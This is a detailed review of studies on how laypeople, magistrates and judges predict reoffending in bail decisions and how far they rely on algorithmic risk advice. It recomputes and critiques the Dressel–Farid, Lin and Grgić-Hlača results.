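People eligible for jury service are adult citizens who can legally be called on to decide whether someone is guilty of a crime, which is not true of everyone in a general pool of crowdworkers. Those who have served have also heard evidence and a judge's explanation of the law in a courtroom. They are a reasonable group for testing how ordinary people with a recognised role in criminal justice respond to machine advice.

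Jurors do not decide bail, however. According to U.S. Courts, a jury "decides the facts of a case", meaning what has already happened. Jurors hear testimony, discuss it with one another and convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. A bail judge usually decides alone, within minutes, and must estimate what a defendant will do in future. People do not have to show any skill at making such estimates to qualify for jury service, and serving on a jury gives them no practice in making them.

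The 2019 task resembled a bail docket more than a trial. Participants judged 50 defendants in about 25 minutes, or about 30 seconds each. That time included making both predictions and rating their confidence twice. They worked alone, without hearing witnesses or discussing the cases with anyone.

Jury service could affect how people respond to advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues expected participants to follow a prediction of "no reoffending" more readily than the opposite, because the presumption of innocence is deeply rooted in the culture. They acknowledge that the standard of proof for a conviction does not strictly apply to bail. People who have heard a judge explain that standard might be especially inclined to give defendants the benefit of the doubt. Testing this would require a comparison group without jury experience, which the 2019 studies did not have.

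### Laypeople who do decide bail

In England and Wales, lay magistrates, who are volunteers and don't need a law degree, can send a defendant to jail before trial. According to JUSTICE's *Remand Decision-Making in the Magistrates' Court* (2023), magistrates' courts make most court bail decisions there, and the decision falls either to a professional district judge or to a bench of usually three lay magistrates, with a legal adviser to help them on the law. The Bail Act 1976 sets a presumption that defendants will go free until trial. The bench may refuse bail for the defendant's own protection, or if it has substantial grounds for believing that the defendant would fail to return, commit an offence or interfere with witnesses. Lay magistrates therefore have to predict how a defendant would behave if released, which US jurors do not do.

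Lay magistrates still differ from the laypeople on Prolific. According to Dhami, advisory committees interview and recommend candidates, who then receive training in court procedure, current legislation and decision-making. Magistrates sit for at least 26 half-days a year, and those in her study had an average of 13 years' experience. They also do not mirror the population. Reports from the 1990s that she cites put the lay magistracy at 98% white and 78% over 40.

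Dhami asked each magistrate to decide 41 invented cases, choosing between unconditional bail, bail with conditions and custody. The cases varied in nine facts: the defendant's age, race, gender, community ties, and previous convictions and bail record; the charge and the strength of the prosecution's case; what the prosecution asked for; and what the police had decided about bail. Seven cases appeared twice under different names. The magistrates' consistency with their own earlier decisions averaged 0.69, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their confidence averaged 8.3 out of 10, but neither the more confident nor the longer-serving magistrates were more consistent. Dhami and Ayton (2001) published the study as a journal article under the thesis's title.

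Dhami described how the magistrates reached their decisions with a rule she calls the Matching Heuristic. The rule starts with the fact that matters most to a given magistrate. If that fact counts against the defendant, as a serious charge might, the rule predicts conditions or custody without using any other facts. Otherwise it moves to the next fact, and if none of a set number of facts counts against the defendant, it predicts unconditional bail. For 75% of the magistrates, the best-fitting version used only one fact. That fact varied between magistrates, but the most common were the defendant's criminal and bail record, the charge and the prosecution's request.

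The evidence for this rule is fairly weak. On seven new cases it predicted 65.6% of decisions, compared with 59.3% for a weighted sum of all nine facts and 63.0% for a simple count of the facts that pointed towards conditions or custody. Bröder applied the same procedure to simulated data in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way* and found that the conclusions drawn from it were not valid. In *On the complexity of traffic judges decisions*, the heuristic fitted the decisions of professional judges nearly as well as a weighted sum. The magistrates may have used more of the information than Dhami's result suggests. She measured their inconsistency and disagreement directly from their answers, so those findings do not depend on the model.

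In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, a later study of real bail decisions in two courts, Dhami again found that a simple heuristic predicted the decisions better than a more complex model. She describes the benches as "passing the buck" because they relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and a previous bench. A magistrate who already relies on the prosecution's request might also rely on a computed recommendation, while one who looks only at the charge might ignore it.

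Neither study tested machine advice. Another study in Dhami's thesis compared magistrates' decisions on hypothetical cases with and without a bail information scheme, which gives the court extra background about the defendant. The extra information made the magistrates more confident but did not change their decisions.

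## How accurate are people without advice?

If people judge 62% of cases correctly on their own and the machine is right in 65%, following the machine every time would raise their accuracy by three percentage points. If they start at 50%, following it would raise their accuracy by 15 points. An experiment may therefore find only a small effect because its participants were already nearly as accurate as the machine. Only people who could tell when the machine was wrong would gain more than the difference in accuracy.

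### The Florida experiment

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) is the usual starting point. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from the COMPAS records of Broward County, Florida, and split them into 20 sets of 50. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 400 people each judged one set, so 20 people judged each defendant. Each description gave seven facts: age, sex, the charge, whether it was a misdemeanour or a felony, earlier adult offences, juvenile felonies, and juvenile misdemeanours. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. After each answer, they saw whether they were right and their accuracy so far. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time.

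Participants were right 62.1% of the time on average, with a median of 64.0%. COMPAS was right about 65.2% of the same defendants. Because 48% of the defendants reoffended, predicting that no one would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. Participants beat that by about 10 points on average, and COMPAS by about 13. For their statistical test, Dressel and Farid took the participants' median accuracy in each of the 20 sets. These medians averaged 62.8%, and the difference from COMPAS was barely significant (*p* = .045).

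Dressel and Farid also took a majority vote among the 20 people who judged each defendant. The votes were right for 67.0% of defendants, slightly more than COMPAS, and had an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS. Dartmouth's announcement, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), describes the non-experts as performing as well as COMPAS, which fits the majority votes better than individuals. A bail judge usually decides alone, so the 62% for individuals is the more relevant figure.

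The votes and COMPAS agreed on 692 of the 1,000 defendants. Together with the two accuracy figures, this implies that both were right about 507 defendants and both were wrong about 185. Only the votes were right for another 163 defendants, and only COMPAS was right for the remaining 145, so the two made many different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to trust would have been right 81.5% of the time, though nobody could choose that well in practice.

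Bansak (2018) re-examined the same data in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* and found that individual scores ranged from 38% to 80%. He takes this as a warning against relying on any one person, but much of the spread could be luck. If all 400 participants had a true accuracy of 62%, scoring each on only 50 cases would still produce results from roughly 42% to 82%.

Bansak's main objection is about calibration. For each defendant, he treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted reoffending as a probability, then compared these shares with how often such defendants reoffended. The shares were too often close to 0% or 100%, and two statistical models were better calibrated. But nobody in the experiment stated a probability, and researchers have to ask for probabilities to find out how well people judge them. If 20 people each think that a defendant has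 a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 may answer "yes", giving a share of 100% even though none of them was certain.

### What feedback teaches

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the Florida experiment had made the task unusually easy because it told people the outcome of each case after they judged it, showed them only a few useful facts, and used cases in which about half of the defendants reoffended. They recruited 645 people on Mechanical Turk and asked each to judge 50 defendants by choosing the probability of reoffending from a scale of 30 options. The scale left out 50%, so every answer could also count as a yes or a no. Participants earned a bonus based on the Brier score.

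The researchers repeated the experiment on four sets of cases. The first two use the same 1,000 Florida defendants but different outcomes. The other two come from records of the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a risk tool common in sentencing and probation.

| Cases | Outcome | Number of cases | Base rate | Accuracy of always predicting "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | New arrest | 1,000 | 48% | 52% |
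| Florida | New violent arrest | 1,000 | 11% | 89% |
| Midwestern state | New arrest | 311 | 29% | 71% |
| Southwestern state | Return to custody | 1,954 | 9% | 91% |

Within each set, Lin and colleagues randomly chose which participants would learn the outcome after each answer. For this group, the researchers counted only the last 10 of the 50 answers, when people had already had 40 cases to learn from.

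On the original Florida task, the results were close to Dressel and Farid's. Participants with feedback were right 64% of the time, those without it 62%, and COMPAS 65%. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to the same facts participants read, and it was right 68% of the time.

For violent arrests, by contrast, participants without feedback were right only 60% of the time, while those with feedback reached 83%. COMPAS and the researchers' own model both reached 89%, which is no better than predicting "no" for everyone. Participants were also less accurate than the tool and the model in both LSI-R sets, and again the gap was larger without feedback.

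The main reason was that participants overestimated the risk of reoffending. Lin and colleagues told everyone the base rate and repeated it as they worked through the cases, but participants who didn't see the outcomes still predicted reoffending far too often. Those who saw the outcomes gradually predicted it less often. Psychologists call this failure to use a stated rate "base-rate neglect", and earlier research had found that people use base rates better when they experience them case by case.

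An invented example shows how much accuracy can depend on the number of arrests a participant predicts. Suppose 11 of 100 defendants are later arrested for violence. A participant predicts an arrest for the 43 who seem riskiest, 7 of whom are later arrested. This gives 36 false positives and 4 false negatives, so 60 of the 100 predictions are correct. If the participant ranks everyone the same way but predicts an arrest only for the riskiest 12, 3 of whom are later arrested, there are 9 false positives and 8 false negatives, so 83 predictions are correct. Accuracy rises by 23 percentage points, although the participant is no better at telling which defendants are dangerous and misses more of those who are later arrested.

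Whether feedback also improved people's ranking is unclear. Lin and colleagues calculated AUC only for participants without feedback, because the others kept changing how they used the scale as they learned.

Participants had little to learn from feedback on Dressel and Farid's original task, where guessing that about half of the defendants would reoffend was nearly correct. On the same Florida defendants, removing feedback lowered accuracy by only about two points. Critics of the study commonly give feedback a larger role. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think that the participants did well probably because the feedback was immediate, and Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, expected people to be much less accurate without it. The balanced base rate seems to have helped participants more than feedback did, since it left them little room to overestimate risk.

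When the base rate is low, advice can also raise accuracy without telling people anything about individual defendants. On the violent arrests, participants without feedback were 60% accurate, but they would have reached 89% by following a machine that predicted "no" for every defendant. When advice improves accuracy on cases like these, researchers need to check whether people have become better at telling defendants apart or only less inclined to predict reoffending.

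### A short list of useful facts

Nearly every fact in the Florida vignettes helps to predict reoffending. Holsinger and colleagues, some of whom have spent much of their careers developing and studying risk tools, argue that this gave participants an advantage over judges, who have to find such facts in a full case file. Giving people a checklist of relevant factors is known to improve their predictions, so Dressel and Farid's participants had a kind of help even without machine advice.

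The short list of facts also left the machine with few advantages. Dressel and Farid found that a model using only age and the number of prior convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. COMPAS collects 137 items, but Holsinger and colleagues note that relatively few of them count towards its risk score. If two facts contain most of the useful information and both are in the vignette, an attentive reader should do nearly as well as a formula.

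Lin and colleagues tested the effect of giving people more information. In the two LSI-R sets, they randomly assigned participants to short or long vignettes. The short ones gave age, sex and the number of past arrests. The long ones gave age and sex, followed by ten sentences in random order, one for each area that the tool scores, such as criminal history, friends and substance use.

The additional facts made little difference to participants' accuracy or AUC. They improved the statistical model's AUC but not its accuracy, because few defendants had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes-or-no answer was nearly always "no". With short vignettes, participants without feedback ranked defendants about as well as a model that used the same facts. With long vignettes, they ranked defendants less well than the model because they made little use of the extra information.

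Suppose a probation office in the southwestern state could supervise only half of its 1,954 people and wanted to include as many as possible of those who would return to custody. Choosing at random would include 50% of them. Choosing by the rankings of participants who read the long vignettes would include 58%, compared with 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' model. Since 9% of the people returned to custody, the participants' rankings would include roughly 100 of them and the model's 140. The differences were smaller in the midwestern set, with 57% for participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model.

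These results support only part of the argument about short vignettes. They show that people gain little from extra relevant facts, but don't test whether irrelevant facts would mislead them. Every fact in the long vignettes came from a risk tool, and Lin and colleagues call for future studies to add distracting material. Until researchers run such studies, we can only guess how much a real case file would lower lay accuracy, though there are good reasons to expect some loss.

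### Inferring judges' mistakes from their rulings

Judges record whether they release a defendant but not how likely they think the defendant is to reoffend, so economists have tried to infer from the rulings how well judges predict. The best-known study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York, where judges are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. It then simulated the results of using the model's predicted risk to decide whom to jail.

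In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed. Alternatively, the court could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that "crime" here mainly means failure to appear.

The researchers estimated how jailed defendants would have behaved by comparing strict and lenient judges, to whom the court assigned cases more or less randomly. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, of whom 7 miss court, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 13 miss court. If their defendants are similar and the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, then 6 of the 20 additional people released miss court. So about 30% of the people whom only the strict judge jails would have missed court if released.

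For defendants like the last 10, whom neither judge releases, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under several assumptions about how much the judges' private information had affected who went to jail. The estimated gains depend partly on observed data and partly on these assumptions.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people with a serious charge as dangerous. Stricter judges jailed additional people from every level of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model follows the judges' general habits but not their variation from case to case, so inconsistency probably caused some of the mistakes.

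A judge might knowingly release a riskier defendant, for instance to let a parent keep a job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan (2024) re-analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges value, and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's improved the results where those mistakes occurred, but the effect of replacing every decision was ambiguous and depended on how one weighs jailing people against the misconduct of those released.

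*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that judges' private information can distort all such estimates, and badly if researchers ignore it. In Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues read magistrates' written reasons for rulings that the researchers' data could not explain. Some forms contained errors, and others mentioned facts missing from the database, such as the details of a violent assault on a defendant's wife or a defendant's custody in another jurisdiction. A ruling that looks mistaken from the court's database may therefore have been reasonable given what the magistrate knew.

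### Why judges have no comparable score

These findings can't be compared with the 62% for laypeople because they don't include an accuracy figure for judges. Rambachan's 20% is a share of judges, not a share of wrong predictions, so it doesn't show how often those judges, or the other 80%, are right. Kleinberg and colleagues' figures are relative changes in crime and jailing under a different release policy.

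Treating each ruling as a prediction, with jail as "yes" and release as "no", would not solve the problem. Suppose two judges know that 50 defendants each have a 20% chance of missing court and another 50 each have a 40% chance. One judge releases all 100. The other finds a 40% risk unacceptable and jails the second group. On average, 10 people in the first group and 20 in the second would miss court if released. The lenient judge would therefore score 70% and the strict judge 60%, even though they differ only in how much risk they will accept.

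Even that calculation requires outcomes for the jailed defendants, which a court does not have. The tasks also differ. The New York judges dealt with everyone who came before them, and the outcome was mainly whether a defendant missed a hearing before the case ended. The Florida participants read seven facts about a defendant and predicted new crime over two years, with a base rate of 48%. Changing only the outcome, to violent arrest, moved the accuracy of people without feedback from 62% to 60% and the tool's from 65% to 89%.

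Professionals also appear to predict less well than formulas. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which risk tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did, and a meta-analysis of 41 studies, covering many kinds of outcome, in which statistical methods reliably outperformed human judgement. Advice could therefore probably help judges, but these studies do not show how much it could help in a bail hearing.

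Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could have judges write down an estimate of each defendant's risk and later show them what happened. Researchers could score those estimates with the same measures they use for laypeople, at least for the defendants whom the judges released. The feedback might correct a tendency to overestimate risk, as it did in the experiment, but Lin and colleagues expect it would be harder to teach judges to rank defendants by risk more accurately.

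## What happened when people with jury experience received advice on bail cases?

In 2019, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran three online studies in which Americans whose profiles reported jury service judged the same 50 past defendants before and after seeing machine advice. In the main study, accuracy rose from 60.2% before the advice to 61.6% after it. The two follow-ups tested whether people would use the advice more if they learned how each case turned out, or if they had money at stake. The paper lists the facts, outcome and advice for every defendant, along with the number of answers that agreed with the advice before and after people saw it. Calculations from these figures help explain why the gain was small and cast doubt on one of the paper's conclusions.

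### The task and the machine's mistakes

The researchers drew the 50 defendants at random from the 1,000 in Dressel and Farid's Florida experiment. They trained a logistic regression to predict a new crime within two years, using 7,214 Florida records that the news organisation ProPublica had published. They used this model instead of showing participants the COMPAS score because the company behind COMPAS does not reveal how it calculates the score, which makes it unclear exactly what the score predicts. The researchers do not mention keeping the 50 cases out of the training data, but this probably matters little with such a simple model and so many records.

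Participants first read that judges in Broward County use a computer program to help with bail decisions, and that a similar program would help them. For each defendant, they read a short description, predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the program's prediction that the defendant "will" or "will not" commit a crime, with a reminder that the program is right for 68% of defendants. With their first answer still visible, they made their prediction and rated their confidence again. In the main study, they earned nothing extra for being right.

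The paper's text gives 18 as the number of defendants, out of 50, who the machine predicted would reoffend. This must be a slip, because the paper's list of cases shows 16. The other published figures also imply 16 such predictions. An accuracy of 68% means 16 mistakes, and the paper reports that 75% of them were false negatives. The machine therefore missed 12 of the 24 people who reoffended and identified the other 12. Adding its four false positives gives 16 predictions of reoffending.

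| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine predicted reoffending | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Machine predicted no reoffending | 12 | 22 | 34 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

The machine's false positive rate was 15% and its false negative rate was 50%. It was right in 75% of its predictions of reoffending and 65% of its predictions of no reoffending, but participants saw the same figure, 68%, with both kinds of prediction. Nine of the 12 reoffenders it missed had no earlier convictions or juvenile charges. One was a 39-year-old man charged with forgery. Only the charge or the defendant's age in the vignette could have made participants suspect that the machine was wrong about such people.

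### How the advice changed people's answers

The 103 participants gave 5,150 answers before the advice and 5,150 after. They changed 390 answers (7.6%), switching to the machine's answer 340 times and away from it 50 times. The number of answers that agreed with the machine rose from 3,692 to 3,982.

About four in ten of the 390 switches made the answer worse. Accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points on 5,150 answers, so helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by about 72. That means about 230 switches were helpful and about 160 were harmful, though each count could be off by two or three because the published accuracy figures are rounded.

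The same figures show whether people could tell good advice from bad. Of the 5,150 answers participants gave before seeing the advice, 1,458 differed from the machine's. The machine gave about 400 more correct answers than the participants overall, and that difference must come entirely from the disagreements, so the machine was right in about 930 of them and wrong in about 528.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Total |
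|---|---|---|---|
| First answer differed from the advice | 930 | 528 | 1,458 |
| Rise in agreement after the advice | 181 | 109 | 290 |
| Rise as a share of disagreements | 19% | 21% | 20% |

Participants moved towards wrong advice about as readily as towards right advice. Their accuracy improved only because the machine was right in 64% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Their accuracy would have been 68% if they had always followed the advice, and 78% if they had switched only when the advice was right.

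A later experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi asked 596 people to predict reoffending from the same Florida records, to judge from a photograph whether someone was over 21, or to predict whether a person on a speed date wanted a second one. The researchers simulated the advice so that they could control its mistakes. When the mistakes were random, participants who disagreed with the advice moved towards it 37% of the time if it was right and 21% of the time if it was wrong.

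Those figures combine all three tasks, so they do not show how well people recognised good advice about defendants. They also combine results from a machine that was right 84% of the time with results from others that were right 60% to 76% of the time, depending on the task. People relied more on the more accurate machine, so part of the gap between 37% and 21% could come from which machine they had, even if nobody could tell when it was wrong.

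In the 2019 study, the advice also changed the balance between false positives and false negatives. Participants predicted reoffending in 48% of their first answers, the same as the share of defendants who reoffended, and in 46% of their answers after the advice. The false positive rate fell from about 38.6% to 34.8%, while the false negative rate rose from about 41.1% to 42.3%. That is roughly 100 fewer false positives and 30 more false negatives.

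Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that people changed their answers and tended to move towards the machine's advice (both *p* < .001), but they do not report a test of the gain in accuracy. If the switches were independent, a split as uneven as 230 to 160 would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 experiments. But switches by the same person or about the same case are related, so the evidence is weaker than that.

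It is more doubtful that the gain would hold for other defendants. Accuracy rose by about 5.2 points on defendants for whom the machine's advice was correct and fell by about 6.6 points on the others. If the effect were identical for every case within each group, its standard deviation across the 50 cases would be 5.5 points. The average effect would then have a standard error of about 0.8 points and a 95% range from just below zero to about 3 points. The effect presumably also varied within the groups, which would widen the range. The study is therefore compatible with no gain on a new random set of defendants.

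### Did people prefer advice that a defendant would not reoffend?

The researchers expected advice of "no reoffending" to have a stronger effect than advice of "reoffending", and they concluded that it did. They report an 8.45% probability that a participant shifts towards the advice when the machine predicts no reoffending, and a 5.7% probability when it predicts reoffending.

These percentages match the share of all answers that changed in either direction, which is not quite what the paper describes. With "no reoffending" advice, 296 of 3,502 answers changed, and with "reoffending" advice, 94 of 1,648 did, which adds up to the 390 changes. Combined with the published totals, these counts also give the number of people who switched to each kind of advice and the number who switched away from it.

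| | Advice: no reoffending | Advice: reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 3,502 | 1,648 |
| First answer differed from the advice | 1,149 | 309 |
| Switched to the advice | 253 | 87 |
| Switched away from the advice | 43 | 7 |
| Rise in agreement | 210 | 80 |
| Rise as a share of all answers | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| Rise as a share of disagreements | 18% | 26% |

"No reoffending" advice had a larger effect than "reoffending" advice as a share of all answers, but a smaller effect as a share of the answers that the advice contradicted. The second comparison holds when only switches to the advice are counted. People switched in 22% of disagreements with "no reoffending" advice and 28% of disagreements with "reoffending" advice.

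This happened because participants predicted reoffending much more often than the machine did (48% of answers versus 32%). "No reoffending" advice therefore contradicted them in a third of the answers it accompanied, compared with less than a fifth for "reoffending" advice. People can only move towards the machine's prediction when they disagree with it, so "no reoffending" advice had more chances to change an answer.

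The researchers hypothesised that the presumption of innocence makes people more receptive to a favourable prediction. The relevant answers for testing this are those where people first disagreed with the prediction, and in those cases people were less receptive to favourable predictions than to unfavourable ones. A court that wants to know how a tool would shift its decisions overall could reasonably use all answers as the denominator instead.

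The reverse conclusion is also uncertain, because the 309 disagreements with "reoffending" advice come from only 16 defendants, and a few unusual cases could account for the higher percentage. The difference the researchers reported was also no longer statistically significant when they allowed for variation between cases (*p* = .089). The study therefore does not seem to show that people are more receptive to one kind of advice than the other.

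In a 2022 experiment, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi compared machines that made mistakes on cases people found hard with equally accurate machines that made mistakes on cases people found easy. When the machine's answer differed from theirs, people switched to it 43% of the time if its mistakes resembled their own and 26% of the time if they did not. The machines whose mistakes were unlike people's still changed more answers overall, because their answers differed from people's more often.

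### Difficult cases and confidence

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also report that participants departed from the advice more often on cases that were difficult for COMPAS. They treated a case as easy if its COMPAS score was at either end of the scale and difficult if it was in the middle. Participants never saw these scores. For the easiest cases, they estimate that 17.6% of participants predicted reoffending when the machine had correctly predicted none. Each of the four steps towards the middle of the scale added 7.2 percentage points to this estimate.

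The researchers infer that people could sense the quality of the advice from the facts of the case. However, they modelled participants' final answers, not how those answers changed after the advice. Most people would expect one of the 50 defendants, a 30-year-old man with 21 earlier convictions, to reoffend with or without the advice, and a formula based on criminal history would predict the same. The result may therefore mean only that the same cases are clear-cut for people and for COMPAS. It does not show that participants relied on the advice selectively. They moved towards right and wrong advice at similar rates, which suggests that they did not.

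The evidence on confidence has a similar weakness. After the advice, people who kept their answer rated their confidence at about 5.6 out of 7 on average if the machine had agreed with them and 4.6 if it had not. The paper concludes that agreement raises confidence and disagreement lowers it. But its model compares confidence across different answers after the advice, rather than in the same answer before and after. People are probably more confident in easy cases, where they also agree with the machine more often. The researchers had asked for confidence both times, so they could have tested the change directly.

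The machine agreed with 3,692 of the participants' first answers, and about 1,120 of those answers (30%) were wrong. If agreement does make people more confident, the advice could do harm that the accuracy figures don't measure, by reassuring a judge who has made a mistake.

### Telling people how each case turned out

In the second study, participants learned the true outcome after every case. Judges get feedback late and on only some cases, for instance when a defendant they released reoffends and comes back to court. The researchers therefore regarded the study's feedback as an upper limit on what a judge could learn.

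Five groups of 20 people took part, for £2.50 each. One group saw the cases in random order. The other four saw them in fixed orders that varied what they learned early on:

- In the "good advice" order, the machine was right in 16 of the first 20 cases.
- In the "bad advice" order, it was right in 8 of the first 20.
- In the "bail advice" order, it predicted no reoffending in 16 of the first 20.
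- In the "jail advice" order, it predicted no reoffending in 8 of the first 20.

All the groups saw the same 50 defendants, so the researchers could vary people's early experience with the machine by changing the order of the cases. They expected people to rely more on a machine that started well. But neither feedback nor the order of the cases significantly affected how often people changed their answers, either in the first 20 cases or in the remaining 30. The researchers concluded that people do not have to learn when to trust machine advice.

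That conclusion is too strong for groups of 20. The paper does not give the estimates for this study, but it does for the third study, which also had 20 people in each new group and the same comparison group of 103. In the third study, the difference in the rate of changed answers had a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% range was about 3.7 points either side of the estimate. The usual rate was 7.6%. If the feedback group changed its answers at exactly that rate, the true rate with feedback could still be between about 4% and 11%. The study could probably have detected a doubling of the rate, but it could easily have missed an increase of a third.

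The comparisons between orders are even less precise, because each group had only 20 people. If individuals varied as much as they did in the third study, the standard error would be about 2.5 points and the range would extend nearly 5 points either side of the estimate. A good start could have raised the rate of changed answers by half without producing a significant result.

There is also reason to expect that the order had little effect in this task. Participants saw the 68% figure with every piece of advice, so those whose machine made early mistakes could reasonably attribute them to bad luck. And 24 of the 50 defendants reoffended, so feedback could not correct the large overestimates of risk that Lin and colleagues found in sets where few defendants reoffended.

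Changing how often people switch would have little effect on accuracy unless it also changed which advice they accepted. In the main study, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones by about 18 per 100 switches. At that ratio, raising the switching rate by 3.7 percentage points would improve accuracy by only 0.7 points. Feedback could have helped more if it taught people to recognise the machine's mistakes, but the paper gives no accuracy figures for the second study.

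### Paying people to be right, or to agree

The third study repeated the main one with bonuses, again with five groups of 20. In the simplest group, participants gained 20 pence for each correct prediction and lost 20 pence for each wrong one. Someone who was right 60% of the time would earn a £2 bonus, doubling the basic payment. Nobody could earn less than the basic £2.

Two groups also gained 20 pence for a correct prediction, but their mistakes had unequal costs. In the false positive group, wrongly predicting reoffending cost 50 pence and wrongly predicting no reoffending cost 10. In the false negative group, these costs were reversed. To earn the most on average, people in the false positive group should have predicted reoffending only if they thought it was more than 70% likely. In the false negative group, the threshold was 30%.

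The last two groups earned 10 pence whenever their final prediction matched the machine's, right or wrong. Under "weak alignment", people who departed from the machine's prediction earned 50 pence if right and lost 20 if wrong. Under "strong alignment", they earned 20 pence if right and lost 50 if wrong.

| Payment | Answers changed, compared with no bonus | Final accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
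|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (main study) | 7.6% of answers | 61.6% | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| For being right | −0.2 points | 59.6% | 40.3% | 40.4% |
| False positives cost more | −1.6 points | 61.1% | 30.2% | 48.3% |
| False negatives cost more | +1.0 point | 58.4% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Weak alignment | +6.2 points | 61.3% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| Strong alignment | +7.9 points | 64.5% | 29.6% | 41.8% |

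The unequal costs influenced people's own predictions. Before seeing the advice, the false positive group predicted reoffending 6.8 percentage points less often than the main study's participants, and the false negative group did so 10.9 points more often. The final error rates moved in the same directions. So the participants understood the bonuses, and the other results are less likely to have arisen because the sums were too small to notice.

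The first three kinds of bonus had no significant effect on how often people changed their answers after the advice. The standard error was 1.9 points for each group, so the 95% range for people who were paid to be right runs from about −3.9 to +3.5 points, or from half the usual rate of changed answers to nearly one and a half times that rate. For the false negative group, the range extends up to +4.7 points, an increase of about 60%. The results do rule out effects as large as those of the alignment bonuses.

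Only the bonuses for matching the machine increased reliance. The weak and strong alignment groups both changed their answers about twice as often as people without a bonus, and the difference between the two groups was not significant (*p* = .495). This similarity is odd, because the two bonuses reward very different behaviour. Suppose a participant thinks the machine has a probability *w* of being wrong about a defendant. Under weak alignment, agreeing always pays 10 pence and disagreeing pays an average of 50*w* − 20(1 − *w*) pence, so disagreeing is the better choice once *w* exceeds 43%. Under strong alignment, the threshold is 86%.

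The threshold was 50% for people paid only to be right. Participants who wanted to maximise their average earnings should therefore have disagreed with the machine slightly more often under weak alignment than when they were paid to be right. But under weak alignment they changed their answers more often after seeing its advice. They may have preferred a guaranteed 10 pence to a gamble, and may also have taken the reward for agreeing as a sign that the researchers trusted the machine.

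Relying more on the advice did not reliably make people more accurate. The weak alignment group had a final accuracy of 61.3%, almost the same as people without a bonus. The strong alignment group reached 64.5%, the highest figure in the three studies, but the paper gives no standard errors for accuracy. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of eight points, the difference between a group of 20 and the 103 people in the main study has a standard error of about two points. The gain of 2.9 points could then be due to chance. The paper also does not report how accurate the strong alignment group was before the advice, so some of the gain may have come from its members' own predictions.

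The comparison group also adds some uncertainty, because the researchers used the main study's participants as the group without a bonus instead of randomly assigning new people to it. The samples came from the same recruitment pool but differed in ethnicity and politics. These differences could affect predictions, but they are unlikely to explain a doubling in the rate of changed answers.

The bonuses show that participants in the main study could have relied on the advice more than they did, although a court could hardly pay judges to agree with a tool. The researchers suggest that participants may have held back partly because they were told repeatedly that the machine was right only 68% of the time. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) later tested warnings of this kind in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*.

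### A second look at each case

The main study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the changes may have come from thinking about the case again.

Participants changed 50 of the 3,692 answers that already agreed with the machine, or 1.4%, even though the advice gave them no reason to. In the 2022 experiment, the share was about 1.5%. If people had reconsidered at the same rate when the machine disagreed with them, second thoughts alone would account for about 20 of the 340 switches to the advice.

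The true number is probably higher, because agreement may have reassured people who would otherwise have changed their minds, and those who disagreed with the machine may have been less sure to begin with. Still, second thoughts could account for most of the switches only if they were far more common among people who disagreed with the machine than among those who agreed. Second thoughts could explain a larger share of the small gain in accuracy, because that gain depends on only about 72 answers.

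The design could also have made the advice look less influential than it would be in court. Participants answered before they saw the prediction, and their answer stayed on the screen while they decided whether to change it. Some may have kept it to be consistent, whereas a judge who receives a score with the case file has not yet given an answer.

### Two years of crime in place of pretrial risk

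According to the abstract, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend before trial, but they were asked about the next two years, which can run well past the end of a case. For people who went to jail, the two years began when they left. Missed court dates did not count. The accuracy figures could be quite different for crimes committed while a case is open.

The two-year outcomes also contain too many reoffenders. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica prepared the file from which the 50 cases come. ProPublica collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if they entered the data by 1 April 2014. It correctly dropped people who entered later and had not reoffended, but it kept 998 who had. Removing those 998 people lowers the reoffending rate in the file from 45.1%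 to 36.2%.

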